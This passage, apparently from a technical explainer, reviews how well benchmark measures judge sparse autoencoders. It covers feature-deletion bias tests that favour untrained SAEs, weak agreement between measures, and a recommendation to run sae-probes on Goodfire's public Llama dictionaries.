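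Two measures failed, both of which test how deleting features changes a classifier's behaviour. One, for example, uses a classifier trained on data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the features most closely linked to gender are deleted. With 500 features deleted, scores on both measures fell as SAE training went on, as though an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On artificial data, a test of the same type as the gender-bias one ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones.

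The other measures were usable but poor at detecting small differences between SAEs. When Chanin compared SAEs of clearly different designs, the measures tended to agree on which was better, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For four variants of one design, the correlation was 0.08, and only seven of 34 scores could reliably separate the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and an SAE can score well on reconstruction by learning the wrong features.

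The gap between 0.90 and 0.87 in Korznikov and colleagues' interpretability results is small but probably not random noise. For one Gemma SAE, Chanin calculated that a difference of 0.016 in interpretability is large enough to trust. One possible reason for such small gaps is that easy tests give similar scores to SAEs of different quality. On Chanin's artificial data, classifiers that could use 16 features detected single concepts with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, even though the SAEs differed widely in how well they matched the true features.

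The most reliable measure was sae-probes, which tests how well a few features can detect each of 113 properties of text. An older version has only five datasets. Researchers could run sae-probes on both of Goodfire's Llama dictionaries, which are public. They would also need to train classifiers on each model's raw activations, because a 70B model may make these properties easier to detect regardless of its dictionary's quality.
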